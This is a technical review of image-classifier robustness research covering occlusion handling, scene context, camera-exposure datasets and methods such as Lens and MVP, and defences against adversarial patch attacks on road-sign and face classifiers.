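Kortylewski and colleagues' CompositionalNets estimate where the occluder is. They keep the early layers of VGG-16, which turn the picture into a grid with a list of features f_p at each position p. They replace the last part of an ordinary network, which combines all the features into one score per label, with a model of how each kind of object produces those features. CompositionalNets are therefore generative classifiers, which choose the label that best explains the image.

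The model has a dictionary of K feature patterns that recur in the training pictures, and many of them correspond to recognisable parts, such as a tyre. For each label y, it learns how likely pattern k is at each position. The probability of the features at position p, if the object is visible there, is

E_{p,y} = Σ_k α_{p,k,y} P(f_p | k)

where α_{p,k,y} is the expected share of pattern k at that position. For a car seen from the side, the share for tyres is high near the bottom corners. Each label has four such tables, for different viewpoints, and the model uses whichever fits best.

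A competing occluder model gives the probability O_p of the same features if something else is in front. Its shares come from pictures without any of the objects, and they are the same at every position, because an obstacle can appear anywhere. After weighting both by a fixed prior probability of occlusion, the model lets the better explanation win at each position. In logarithms, the score of a label is

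S_y = Σ_p max(log E_{p,y}, log O_p)

In an invented example with four positions, a bush hides one corner of a car. The log probabilities for "car" are −1, −1, −1 and −9, a total of −12, and for "bus" they are −3, −3, −3 and −2, a total of −11. Without an occluder model, the classifier chooses "bus" because of the bush. If the occluder model gives −4 everywhere, its score replaces the −9 for "car", whose total rises to −7, while "bus" stays at −11. The bush can then lower the score for "car" by only a limited amount. The positions where the occluder model scores higher also form a map of the obstacle, although no obstacles were marked in the training pictures. The occluder's location is thus inferred as a hidden variable, like the manipulation variable in deep CAMA.

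On vehicles that were 60 to 80% hidden, the best CompositionalNet reached 86.3% accuracy after training only on fully visible vehicles, more than VGG-16 achieved with either kind of altered training image. Training with pasted objects raised it to 90.4%. Only 73 test photographs had this much occlusion, so each counts for 1.4 percentage points, but the lead over plain VGG-16 was 17 photographs. A longer paper with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found that the best results came from both learning features that withstand occlusion and discarding the occluder.

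The method did not generalise well to more varied objects. In Kassaw and colleagues' benchmark, it was the least accurate model on partly hidden objects, scoring 44.0% when more than half of the object was hidden, against 55.4% for VGG-16. It also did worse than VGG-16 on fully visible objects (67.9% against 75.5%), so most of the shortfall was not due to occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of objects and scenes. A table of where parts belong probably suits a car better than a cat, which can curl up or stretch out.

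### Greying out the occluder

An occluder hides detail, and its own pattern interferes with classification. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) address both effects in *OASIC*. They tested their method on images of 196 car models, with foliage, smoke or rubble digitally pasted over up to 90% of the picture.

The method first compares each region of the picture with clean reference photographs, one for each model of car. A region that resembles nothing in them receives a high anomaly score, whether it shows leaves or smoke. The program then needs a threshold t above which it treats a pixel as covered. Otsu's method, a standard technique from 1979, picks the threshold that maximises

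ω₀ω₁(μ₀ − μ₁)²

where ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of pixels below and above t, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average scores. For four pixels with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.12, and one between 0.1 and 0.2 gives only 0.05. The program therefore treats the pixels at 0.8 and 0.9 as covered, and replaces everything above the threshold with mid-grey.

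OASIC estimates the severity of the occlusion by averaging the anomaly score over the whole picture. The researchers had fine-tuned a set of classifiers on pictures with random grey regions, with a different maximum coverage for each classifier, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Each classifier did best on pictures covered to about its own maximum. If the estimated severity is 0.62, OASIC uses the classifier trained on coverings of up to 60%.

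Gijzen and colleagues measured the area under the accuracy curve without dividing by clean accuracy. On this measure, OASIC scored 18.5 points higher than a classifier trained on occluded pictures and 23.7 points higher than one trained on clean pictures. The classifier trained on occluded pictures was trained only on objects hidden by vegetation, and it was tested on pictures without greying. OASIC's combination of greying and choosing a classifier worked better than either step alone.

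Greying adds no information about the car. If Y is the label, X the picture and g the greying step, information theory gives

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. A perfect classifier could therefore gain nothing from greying. A real one responds to leaves as well as to the car, and the leaves can raise the score of a wrong label. With the same region covered, vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than plain grey did, and maps of the network's attention showed it shifting towards them.

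Kassaw and colleagues' results support this explanation. With more than half of the object hidden, DeiT labelled 74.8% of objects correctly behind black boxes but 35.9% behind zebra-print boxes. "Zebra" was one of the possible labels, which may explain some of the errors. Swin's accuracy fell only two points when the pattern changed, so some models resist such distraction without masking.

Greying also makes the test pictures resemble the training pictures, since OASIC's classifiers were all trained on pictures with grey regions. This probably matters a good deal, because a plain colour can itself cause errors. In King and colleagues' study, the older networks did worst with black bars.

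OASIC finds occluders least reliably when they cover most of the picture. With 20% covered by vegetation, a covered pixel had a higher anomaly score than a visible one about 96% of the time. With 80% covered, the figure fell to 67% for vegetation and 58% for rubble, where guessing would give 50%. Otsu's threshold also splits the pixels of a completely visible car into two groups, so the program greys out some of the car. OASIC provides no guarantee about the label, unlike the masking methods that come with a proof.

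### Help from the surrounding scene

The surroundings can suggest what a hidden object is. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, trained one network to recognise the scene and combined its answer with the output of a YOLO detector. For each object o in a box b, they multiplied the detector's score by how often that object occurs in scene s, and chose the label with the largest product:

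P(o | b) × P(o | s)

The detector might score a half-hidden can in a refrigerator 0.5 for tomato soup and 0.4 for Diet Coke. In the researchers' photographs of ten groceries, none of the objects in refrigerators were tomato soup and 12.8% were Diet Coke. Multiplying each score by the item's frequency gives 0 for tomato soup and about 0.05 for Diet Coke, so the label changes to Diet Coke.

This raised accuracy on partly hidden groceries from 51.1% to 57.4% with a detector trained only on fully visible ones. When the training set also included partly hidden ones, the gain fell to 1.9 points, but accuracy rose to 81.1%. A version of CompositionalNets that also accounts for context scored below 10% on the same cluttered pictures.

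The same rule can also cause errors. Tomato soup never appeared in a refrigerator in the pictures, so its product there is always zero, even when its label is clearly visible. The pictures all came from one home, and another household may keep its food elsewhere. Most of the remaining errors confused objects that belong in the same scene, and knowing the scene does not help tell these apart.

On photographs of litter, the rule lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 28.6%, and the system no longer recognised any cups. Cups made up 5.4% to 5.7% of the litter on pavement, vegetation and sand alike, so knowing the surface barely helped to identify them. Plastic bags made up 25% to 32%, so the multiplication favours them on all three surfaces. The detector has already learned from its training pictures that bags are common, and the rule counts this again. If the box and the scene give independent evidence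 about the object, as is usually assumed, the product should also be divided by P(o), the object's overall frequency, to remove the double counting.

King and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each scene. This raised accuracy from 70.3% to 85.5% on groceries and from 29.7% to 37.9% on litter. But each detector learned from fewer pictures, and the share of litter cans that the system found fell from 50% to zero.

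## The same objects photographed at hundreds of camera settings

Many of the occlusion tests pasted a covering onto an existing photograph. Researchers have mostly tested lighting and camera effects in the same way, by altering the pixels of photographs taken in good conditions. Three collections from 2024 and 2025 instead contain photographs taken under different lighting and camera settings, and they reveal errors that the altered photographs do not.

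### Altering finished pictures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known set of altered pictures. It consists of ImageNet's validation pictures with 15 kinds of damage, each applied at five strengths. The damage includes noise, several kinds of blur, snow, fog, changes of brightness and JPEG compression. Researchers are not supposed to train on these alterations, because the test is meant to measure how well a model handles damage it has not seen.

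Fog is harder to cope with than a change of brightness, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

Here E_{s,c} is the error rate for damage c at strength s. Averaged over the 15 kinds of damage, ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. But its error rate on clean pictures was also lower (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%), so a second measure subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing.

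The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose an old network mislabels 40% of clean pictures and 70% of damaged ones, and a new network mislabels 25% and 56%. The new network scores 56/70, or 80%, on the first measure, which is an improvement. It scores 103% on the second, which is slightly worse than the old network, because damage raises its error rate by 31 percentage points and the old network's by only 30. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet, accuracy on damaged pictures rose mainly because accuracy on all pictures rose.

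*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) is an earlier, similar test for road signs. The researchers used a video-editing program to add 12 kinds of change, at five strengths, to footage from Belgian streets and scenes from a game engine. They cropped out more than two million pictures of 14 types of sign. They trained seven simple classifiers, including a small neural network, on clean pictures of real signs. Severe overexposure and severe blur each cut the accuracy of every classifier by at least 27%. Accuracy did not always fall as the simulated lens got dirtier, because the researchers spread the dirt over the whole frame and it often missed the sign.

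Darkening cost the classifiers a few percent at most. Temel and colleagues attribute this to a step that rescaled each picture before classification. If a program darkens a picture x by multiplying every pixel by k, and the classifier's software first divides the picture by its overall size, the factor cancels:

kx / ‖kx‖ = x / ‖x‖

The classifier then receives almost the same numbers as before. A camera that underexposes a sign by five stops collects only 1/32 of the light, so its picture is much noisier, and rescaling brightens the noise along with the sign. The small loss in this test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can read signs in the dark. Overexposure did more harm even when simulated by editing, probably because pixels pushed past the maximum value all turn the same white and rescaling cannot separate them.

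Newer road sign datasets cover more countries and more types of sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces one of them, TS-1M, and warns that high accuracy on a test set does not guarantee accuracy on the road.

### One hundred scenes in SNAP

For SNAP, Kotseruba and Tsotsos put two to five objects of one kind, such as cups, ties or keyboards, on a grey table in a blacked-out room. They arranged each of ten kinds of object in ten ways, making 100 scenes. Two LED panels lit each scene first at 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, and then at 10 lux, like twilight. At each level, a computer stepped a Canon camera through all 630 combinations of 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures. This took 40 to 60 minutes per scene. The researchers threw away pictures in which more than 95% of the pixels were pure black or pure white and kept 37,558,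 an average of 376 per scene.

The design removes most other causes of error. The objects stood in their usual positions against a plain background, with little in front of them. They did not move, so long exposures caused no motion blur. SNAP therefore measures the effects of brightness, noise and depth of field, but not the effect of blur from a camera on a moving car.

Camera settings are spread evenly in SNAP but very unevenly in the collections that developers use for training. Besides the popular ISO values, photographs in those collections cluster at apertures of f/2.8, f/4, f/5.6 and f/8 and at shutter speeds of 1/30, 1/60 and 1/125 s. Most of their photographs show well-lit places. Pictures from the rest of the web may differ, because nearly half of the images with camera data came from two collections built from Flickr and Wikipedia.

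Kotseruba and Tsotsos ran 23 classifiers on SNAP. Only two, both versions of CLIP, were about as accurate on average as on ImageNet. The others lost between 10 and 50% in accuracy, although the scenes were simpler than most ImageNet pictures. All the models did best within two stops of the ideal exposure, and in that range eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. Poor exposure therefore explains most of the loss for the strongest models.

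Weaker models lose some accuracy because of ImageNet's training pictures rather than the camera settings. ImageNet's pictures of phones mostly date from before 2009 and show flip phones and phones with keyboards, while many of its pictures labelled "iPod" look like modern phones. Many of the models trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of SNAP's phones. Phones are one of SNAP's ten kinds of object, so a model that misses all of them loses about 10 percentage points of accuracy at any camera setting.

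Underexposure hurt the classifiers more than overexposure did, but the reverse was true of the 16 detectors the researchers also tested. A car maker therefore could not infer from a classifier's weaknesses which lighting its detector handles worst. Most of the detectors' errors were missed or mislabelled objects rather than badly placed boxes.

Large models trained on many pictures coped best. Every classifier above 80% accuracy had at least 200 million parameters and had been trained on at least 400 million images. One of them, a version of ConvNeXt trained on two billion captioned pictures, stayed above 70% accuracy on nearly black pictures five stops too dark and on nearly white ones eight stops too bright. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suggest that it did so because its training set contained more varied exposures. The model was also one of the largest, so the experiment cannot show whether its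 training data or its size explains the result.

### When near-identical pictures get different labels

Different combinations of camera settings can give the same exposure, so SNAP contains many sets of equally bright pictures of the same scene that look nearly identical. A reliable classifier should give every picture in a set the same label.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos give each picture a score of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. For each set, they divide the standard deviation of the scores, σ, by their mean, μ. A model's sensitivity is the percentage of sets for which this ratio is greater than one. If a share p of the pictures in a set has the correct label, then

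σ/μ = √(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p)/p)

which is greater than one only when p is below one half. A set of ten pictures with three correct labels has a ratio of 1.5 and counts as inconsistent. A set with seven correct labels has a ratio of 0.65 and does not, although the model has contradicted itself just as often.

By this measure, even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the sets, and some others on more than 20%. The share of sets with mixed labels must be higher, because the measure leaves out every set in which the model was right more than half the time. Some of the sets it counts are so dark or bright that errors are unsurprising, but the researchers also found high sensitivity to camera settings among well-exposed pictures. A camera's automatic mode constantly chooses among such equivalent settings, so the same sign in the same light could get a different label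 depending on which combination the camera picks.

Tsotsos and colleagues, who had found detectors similarly erratic on COCO, also compared neural networks with older, hand-designed methods for finding distinctive points in an image. The neural networks had no orderly range of settings in which they worked well. Each older method had one and worked badly outside it, so an engineer could have looked up which settings to use.

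### People and vision-language models

Forty-three people and 13 vision-language models then answered the same questions about SNAP's pictures. They named the kind of object or counted the objects, with or without a list of answers to choose from. Each person saw 200 pictures on a calibrated screen in a dark room. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask that interrupted visual processing, because the researchers wanted to compare the models with a person's first glance.

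Across all exposures, people answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 77% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 74% for DeepSeek-VL-7B and 68% for VILA1.5-7B. On well-exposed pictures, people did better than these models, peaking at 89% against 80%, 78% and 77% respectively. The human lead came from the harder questions. When the task was only to pick the kind of object from a list, four models beat the human peak of 98.3%.

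People did no better than chance on pictures more than three stops too dark, which lowered their average. They stayed accurate on overexposed pictures and beat nearly every model on them.

The models probably outperformed people on dark pictures largely because they received exact pixel values. A model can distinguish a brightness of 3 from one of 5 on a scale of 255, while a person has a fifth of a second to see the difference on a nearly black screen. A person standing in the same room at 10 lux would easily recognise a cup. The scoring put the models at a disadvantage because it counted answers as wrong if they weren't in the requested format, and several models wrote long explanations when the answer should have been one number. All 13 were also fairly small models that anyone could download, so larger or newer ones may do better.

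### Photographs of a screen and of prints

SNAP contains photographs of real objects, but of only ten kinds. Baek and colleagues covered 200 kinds in ImageNet-ES by showing 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a television in a dark room with two ceiling lamps and taking 202,000 photographs of the screen. In the test half, each of 1,000 pictures was photographed with the lamps on and off, at 27 manual settings and in five shots with automatic exposure.

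A television gives off its own light, so room lamps affect its picture less than they would affect a road sign. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the same 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them under six arrangements of the lamps. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

The table gives accuracy from the 2025 paper. The columns for 27 settings are averages over all of them.

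| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, 27 settings | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, 27 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 66.3% | 33.6% | 21.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |
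| Mean of 12 models | 90.7% | 59.8% | 65.6% | 34.2% | 21.4% |

The 27 settings combine three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures, and the darkest and brightest are about 17 stops apart. Many of the pictures are far too dark or too bright to be useful, so a low average over all of them is expected. The low accuracy with automatic exposure is more worrying, because most cameras use it. On the screen, automatic exposure gave lower accuracy on average than picking one of the 27 settings at random. Tsotsos and colleagues report that it also gave some of the worst results for older methods of finding the most noticeable parts of an image.

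Under automatic exposure, models did far better on Yuan and colleagues' large, closely framed prints than on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Their test used only 20 pictures, but the difference is so large that something about the set-up of ImageNet-ES Diverse, such as its lamps or the way the camera measured the light, must have made automatic exposure do badly.

Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy on photos of the screen by 2 to 4 points under automatic exposure and by up to 18 points at a fixed manual setting. A setting that suits one kind of lighting can therefore fail in another, even when the object photographed is a screen that emits its own light.

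Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a photographed screen may not show how light falls on a solid object. Prints reflect light as a sign does, but they are also flat. Because everything in the picture is the same distance from the lens and nothing moves, neither a wide aperture nor a slow shutter causes blur. A long exposure through a wide aperture therefore has almost no drawbacks in either collection. A camera on a car travelling at 50 km/h would move 3.5 metres during a quarter-second exposure, which would blur the picture.

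### Training on photographs of the screen

Training a network on altered pictures may not prepare it for real cameras if the alterations misrepresent what cameras do. Baek and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 further on several versions of a small set of ImageNet pictures. One version used two popular alteration methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a modified image-processing network. Another version replaced half of the training pictures with photographs of the screen, leaving out those too distorted to recognise.

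| Training pictures | Accuracy on originals | On ImageNet-C | On ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, cropped and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With digital alterations | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With photographs of the screen | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on digitally altered images raised accuracy by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C, which also consists of digitally altered images, but lowered it slightly on real photographs. Training on photographs of the screen raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by less than one point on ImageNet-C.

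However, the screen photographs had the advantage of coming from the same camera, television and room as the test, with only the pictures and exact settings changed. The network may have learned what that television looks like through that camera, and the experiment does not show whether the gain would carry over to a different camera or television.

Other results in the same paper suggest that training on digitally altered pictures may still help with real cameras. A ResNet-50 trained from the start with AugMix, DeepAugment and a larger version of ImageNet reached 61.4% over all manual settings, against 50.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, though the extra data may account for some or all of the difference. More elaborate methods first learn how images vary, for example by modelling the lighting, and then train on that variation.

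### How Lens chooses a photograph

Baek and colleagues' second paper leaves the classifier alone and changes the photograph it receives. Their method, Lens, takes several shots of a scene at different settings, runs the classifier on all of them and keeps the shot on which the classifier is most confident. If P is the set of available settings and x_p is the shot taken with setting p, Lens chooses

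p̂ = the p in P with the highest Q(x_p), where Q(x_p) = max_k (share of label k for x_p)

Suppose a model's softmax output gives "yield" 40% for a dark shot of a sign, "stop" 85% for a medium one and "stop" 60% for a bright one. Lens keeps the medium shot, which has the highest score, and returns "stop". The method needs no correct labels or training, and it can choose different settings for different models and scenes.

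Confidence is a crude measure of picture quality, but it worked better than the more sophisticated scores Baek and colleagues tried, which other researchers had designed to detect images unlike the training set. With ResNet-18, a small network, Lens reached 73.8% on the screen using confidence and at most 53.4% using any of four such scores. Those scores were meant to detect unfamiliar objects, while the objects here were familiar but badly lit.

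The table shows mean accuracy for the 12 models. "Best single setting" is the setting with the highest average accuracy over all models and pictures. "Best setting per picture" counts a picture as correct if any of the 27 shots gets the right label. Both require the correct labels, so a real camera could not use them.

| Choice of setting | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
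| Best single setting | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens, choosing from 27 shots | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting per picture | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat automatic exposure by about 26 points in both collections. On prints, EfficientNet-B3 with Lens also outperformed OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, 55.7% to 45.5%, even though OpenCLIP-h is about 50 times as large.

On prints, though, Lens was only 1.5 points better than the best single setting. An engineer could have got most of its gain there by finding one good setting and leaving the camera on it. That would not work on a road, where the light varies far more than it did under six arrangements of two lamps, but the prints still provide little evidence that choosing a new setting for each picture is worthwhile. The evidence from the screen is stronger, because Lens led by 12 points there.

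The paper's largest reported gain, 47.58%, is the difference in percentage points for DINOv2-g on prints between Lens (82.9%) and the average over the 27 settings (35.3%). That average includes all the nearly black and nearly white pictures. The same model gained 20.1 points over automatic exposure. The largest gain over automatic exposure was 46.5 points, for ResNet-50 on the screen.

### Fewer shots, less time

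A camera needs 2.41 seconds to take 27 shots, and a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time, so Baek and colleagues tested three ways of choosing a smaller set of candidate settings. The simplest picks settings at random. The second divides the range of settings into a grid and picks from every cell so that the shots differ. For six shots, however, the grid has only one cell, which makes this method the same as picking at random. The third picks the settings with the shortest exposures, and its 18 fastest shots take 0.16 seconds.

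| | All 27 shots | 6 random shots | 18 fastest shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture time | 2.41 s | 0.53 s | 0.16 s |
| ResNet-18, screen | 73.8% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18, prints | 34.6% | 26.9% | 25.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, screen | 77.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, prints | 39.6% | 32.4% | 31.4% |

The paper reports that the shorter sets maintain accuracy. This is true on the screen but not on prints, where using the 18 fastest shots lowered accuracy by 9.5 points for ResNet-18 and 8.2 points for EfficientNet-B0. Those shots include no quarter-second exposures, and a dimly lit print stays dark without a long exposure, while a television is bright enough not to need one. Road signs are more like the prints, and a moving car could not use the long exposures anyway. Both networks were still more accurate with the fastest shots than with automatic exposure, which gave 13.1% for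 ResNet-18 and 19.9% for EfficientNet-B0.

The capture times are also optimistic. The 0.16 seconds is just the sum of the exposure times for nine shots at 1/60 s and nine at 1/1000 s (0.159 seconds before rounding). It leaves out the time a camera needs to change its settings and store each picture, and the time the network needs to classify them. When the team collected the photographs, it paused for a second after each change of setting. The 0.16 seconds also covers only 18 shots, whereas the gain of 47.58 points required all 27.

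### Several shots and a vote

MVP, a later method from the same university, keeps several shots and takes a vote among the model's predictions for them. Im, Lee and colleagues designed it for vision-language models such as CLIP and describe it in *Measurement Plasticity* (2026), first released in December 2025. They were concerned that a model can be confident about a picture it has misclassified, so MVP chooses shots by how closely their internal features in the network resemble those of ordinary photographs.

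The program first makes 63 cropped or flipped copies of each shot. From the most confident 30% of the copies, it calculates the mean μ and the variance σ² of the network's features in each of its first three layers. It then compares them with the values for ordinary ImageNet pictures, μ_s and σ_s². Shot i gets the score

S_i = −(1/L) Σ_l (‖μ_{i,l} − μ_{s,l}‖² + ‖σ²_{i,l} − σ²_{s,l}‖²)

where l is the layer and L is the number of layers, here three. The score is close to zero if the shot produces features like those of an ordinary photograph and strongly negative if it does not. Early layers respond to edges, colours and texture, which exposure changes directly. When the researchers used the last layers, which respond more to what the object is, accuracy on prints fell from 67% to about 19%.

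MVP keeps the five highest-scoring shots, which together with their copies make 320 pictures. For each picture, it calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each label. Entropy is low when the model gives one label most of the probability. A 90:10 split between two labels has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. MVP then keeps the 3% of pictures with the lowest entropy, about nine, and each counts as one vote for its top label.

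| Method, with CLIP | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure, no adaptation | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| Automatic exposure, best method that adapts after capture | 58.2% | 41.7% |
| Lens, best result | 84.9% | 65.2% |
| MVP | 87.9% | 67.3% |

Taking better photographs helped far more than processing automatic ones. Digitally varying the brightness and colour of the automatic photographs mostly lowered accuracy, which suggests that software cannot restore information lost in the exposure. MVP's lead over Lens is much smaller, at two to three points, and depends partly on using ImageNet, the source of the test pictures, as the reference collection. With a different reference collection and the standard version of CLIP, MVP matched Lens at 82.5% on the screen but still led by 2.7 points on prints.

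Most of the remaining benefit seems to come from voting. With five shots each, choosing by resemblance beat choosing by confidence by only 0.9 points on the screen and 0.5 points on prints. A vote over all 27 shots came within a point of the full method. With only the 18 fastest shots, MVP's accuracy on prints dropped to 55.9%. Im and colleagues recommend MVP for still scenes, such as those in surveillance, inspection and surgery.

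### When the most confident shot is wrong

Lens relies on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong. This usually holds for poor exposures, or Lens would not have gained so much. But Im and colleagues looked at the shots Lens chose on prints and found that the classifier was highly confident about many mislabelled ones, even though their features in the network were far from those of the ordinary photographs in the reference set. Baek and colleagues also blame overconfidence for the 17.5-point gap on prints between Lens and the best setting for each picture, although luck accounts for some of that gap.

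This may also be why Lens did slightly worse than automatic exposure on Yuan and colleagues' prints. If ordinary exposures are already good, searching for the shot with the most confident prediction adds chances of choosing one that is confident but wrong.

An attacker could make this much worse. In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, the classifier gave a wrong speed limit a probability of 0.99 in several photographs of a stop sign with stickers on it. Suppose a camera takes five shots of such a sign, and the classifier labels four "stop" with about 70% confidence and one "Speed Limit 80" with 99%. A vote among the five shots would return "stop", but Lens would return the speed limit. Because Lens uses the shot with the highest confidence, the attacker needs the pattern to produce a confident wrong answer at only one of the settings.

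MVP's vote might not help in this case. It counts only the nine or so pictures, out of 320, on which the classifier is most confident, and 64 of the 320 come from the misread shot. If the sticker makes the classifier most confident on those 64, they can supply every vote. Giving each shot one vote would prevent this, but a sticker that fools the classifier at most exposures would still change the result. Neither team tested its method on attacked signs.

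## Defending against a patch: training on the worst rectangle, and masks that carry a proof

Adjusting the exposure does not remove a sticker, so the classifier has to label the picture correctly with the sticker in it. Some researchers train the network on pictures containing patches computed to cause errors. Others systematically cover parts of the picture before classifying it, and can prove for many pictures that no patch up to a stated size will change the label.

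### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, wanted one defence that would work against several physical attacks. Stickers on a stop sign look nothing like the patterned glasses that other researchers had used to fool face recognition, but both cover a small part of the picture with a computed pattern. Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks on pictures with a computed rectangle in the most damaging position they could find. The training searches for the network parameters θ that achieve

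min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change δ in the permitted set S that makes the loss largest, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed pictures. In practice, the computer alternates between attacking a few pictures and adjusting the network, so each new attack is against the latest version of the network.

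Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula with a different S, which lets every pixel change by at most a small amount ε on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Wu and colleagues allowed any pattern, but only inside a rectangle of fixed size. On road-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the rectangle was 7 by 7, about 5% of the picture.

Computing the worst pattern for every position would take too long, so the researchers chose the position first. In the full search, the program moves a plain grey rectangle across the picture two pixels at a time and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then computes the pattern there. The faster method uses the gradient, which measures how strongly a slight change to each pixel affects the loss. The program adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only at the ten positions with the largest sums.

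For the test, Wu and colleagues used the LISA-CNN design and 40 pictures of stop signs. They digitally added stickers in the positions Eykholt and colleagues had used for RP2, and computed their pattern over 1,000 steps to cause any wrong label.

| Training | Clean signs of 16 types | Stop signs without stickers | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial, small changes everywhere | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
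| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, shortlist | 95.8% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |

The training rectangles differed from the stickers in shape and position, so the network must have learned something more general than how to resist this one attack. The training also lowered accuracy on clean signs, by 6 points with the full search and 3 with the shortlist.

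The exact figures for rectangle training depend on minor choices, such as the number of steps used to compute each rectangle's pattern. The table's figures come from training with 30 steps. With 20 steps, accuracy on stickered signs after training with the full search was only 79%, lower than with the shortlist. The difference between the two searches may be due to chance, but even 79% is far above the 42.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

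The results for glasses were similar. The networks were trained to recognise ten people, and the frames covered 6.5% of each face picture. The best networks from ordinary adversarial training were less than 40% accurate under strong attacks, and less than 70% accurate even without the glasses. Randomised smoothing fell below 20% accuracy under these attacks. Networks trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture were much more accurate than either.

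In a test with square patches on faces, training on rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels, about 10% of the picture, still worked when the patch was somewhat larger than the rectangle, but failed when it was two and a half times the size. With 10% of the picture covered, accuracy was 41.2% after ordinary training, 34.4% after adversarial training on small changes and 97.8% after rectangle training. Accuracy after rectangle training was still 97.2% when the patch covered 15% of the picture, but fell to 81.2% at 20% and 24.2% at 25%.

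### Why small changes everywhere are poor preparation for a sticker

Suppose a very simple classifier computes the score for "stop" by multiplying each pixel i by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the score can fall by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|, summed over the whole picture. A patch that can change its pixels by up to 255 can lower the score by at most 255 Σ|wᵢ|, summed over only the pixels it covers.

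If the sizes of all the weights add up to 1 and ε is 16, small changes everywhere can lower the score by 16, however the weight is distributed. A patch over 5% of the picture can lower it by about 13 if the weight is spread evenly, but by about 128 if half the weight lies under the patch. Training on the worst rectangle discourages the classifier from relying on one small region, whereas adversarial training on small changes only limits the total weight.

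Real networks are more complicated, but Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their adversarially trained road-sign network was 86.8% accurate when every pixel could change by up to 8, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary network. The training worked against the kind of attack it used but helped much less against stickers. Raising ε was not a solution, because at 32 the network labelled only 65.6% of clean signs correctly.

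Conversely, training on rectangles did not protect networks against small changes to every pixel. When an attacker could change every pixel of a face picture by up to 4, no network trained on rectangles was more than 3.4% accurate. A developer who expects both kinds of attack would have to train for both.

### Stronger attacks and other unproved defences

The two-step search has a weakness, because the worst place for a grey rectangle may not be the worst place for a computed pattern. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) trained a network to choose the position and the pattern together. Its patches covering 2% of a face picture succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the full two-step search. With 5% of a road-sign picture covered, the rates were closer, at 91.3% and 89.4%.

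These attacks targeted ordinarily trained networks, so the figures do not show how well rectangle training would protect against them. Li and Ji also trained classifiers against their own attack and report that these resisted patches better than classifiers trained on rectangles. A better search for patches during training therefore seems to help, but an even better search might still find patches that fool these classifiers.

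*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) proposed a defence specifically against RP2. The stickers produce sharp spikes in the feature maps, the grids of numbers that the network's first layer computes from the picture, and blurring these maps should flatten the spikes. With stickers computed on the unprotected LISA-CNN, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. Blurring the picture itself over 5-by-5-pixel squares reduced this to 67.5%, and blurring the feature maps by the same amount reduced it to 17.5%. But blurring the feature maps also cut accuracy on clean stop signs from 100% to 87.5%.

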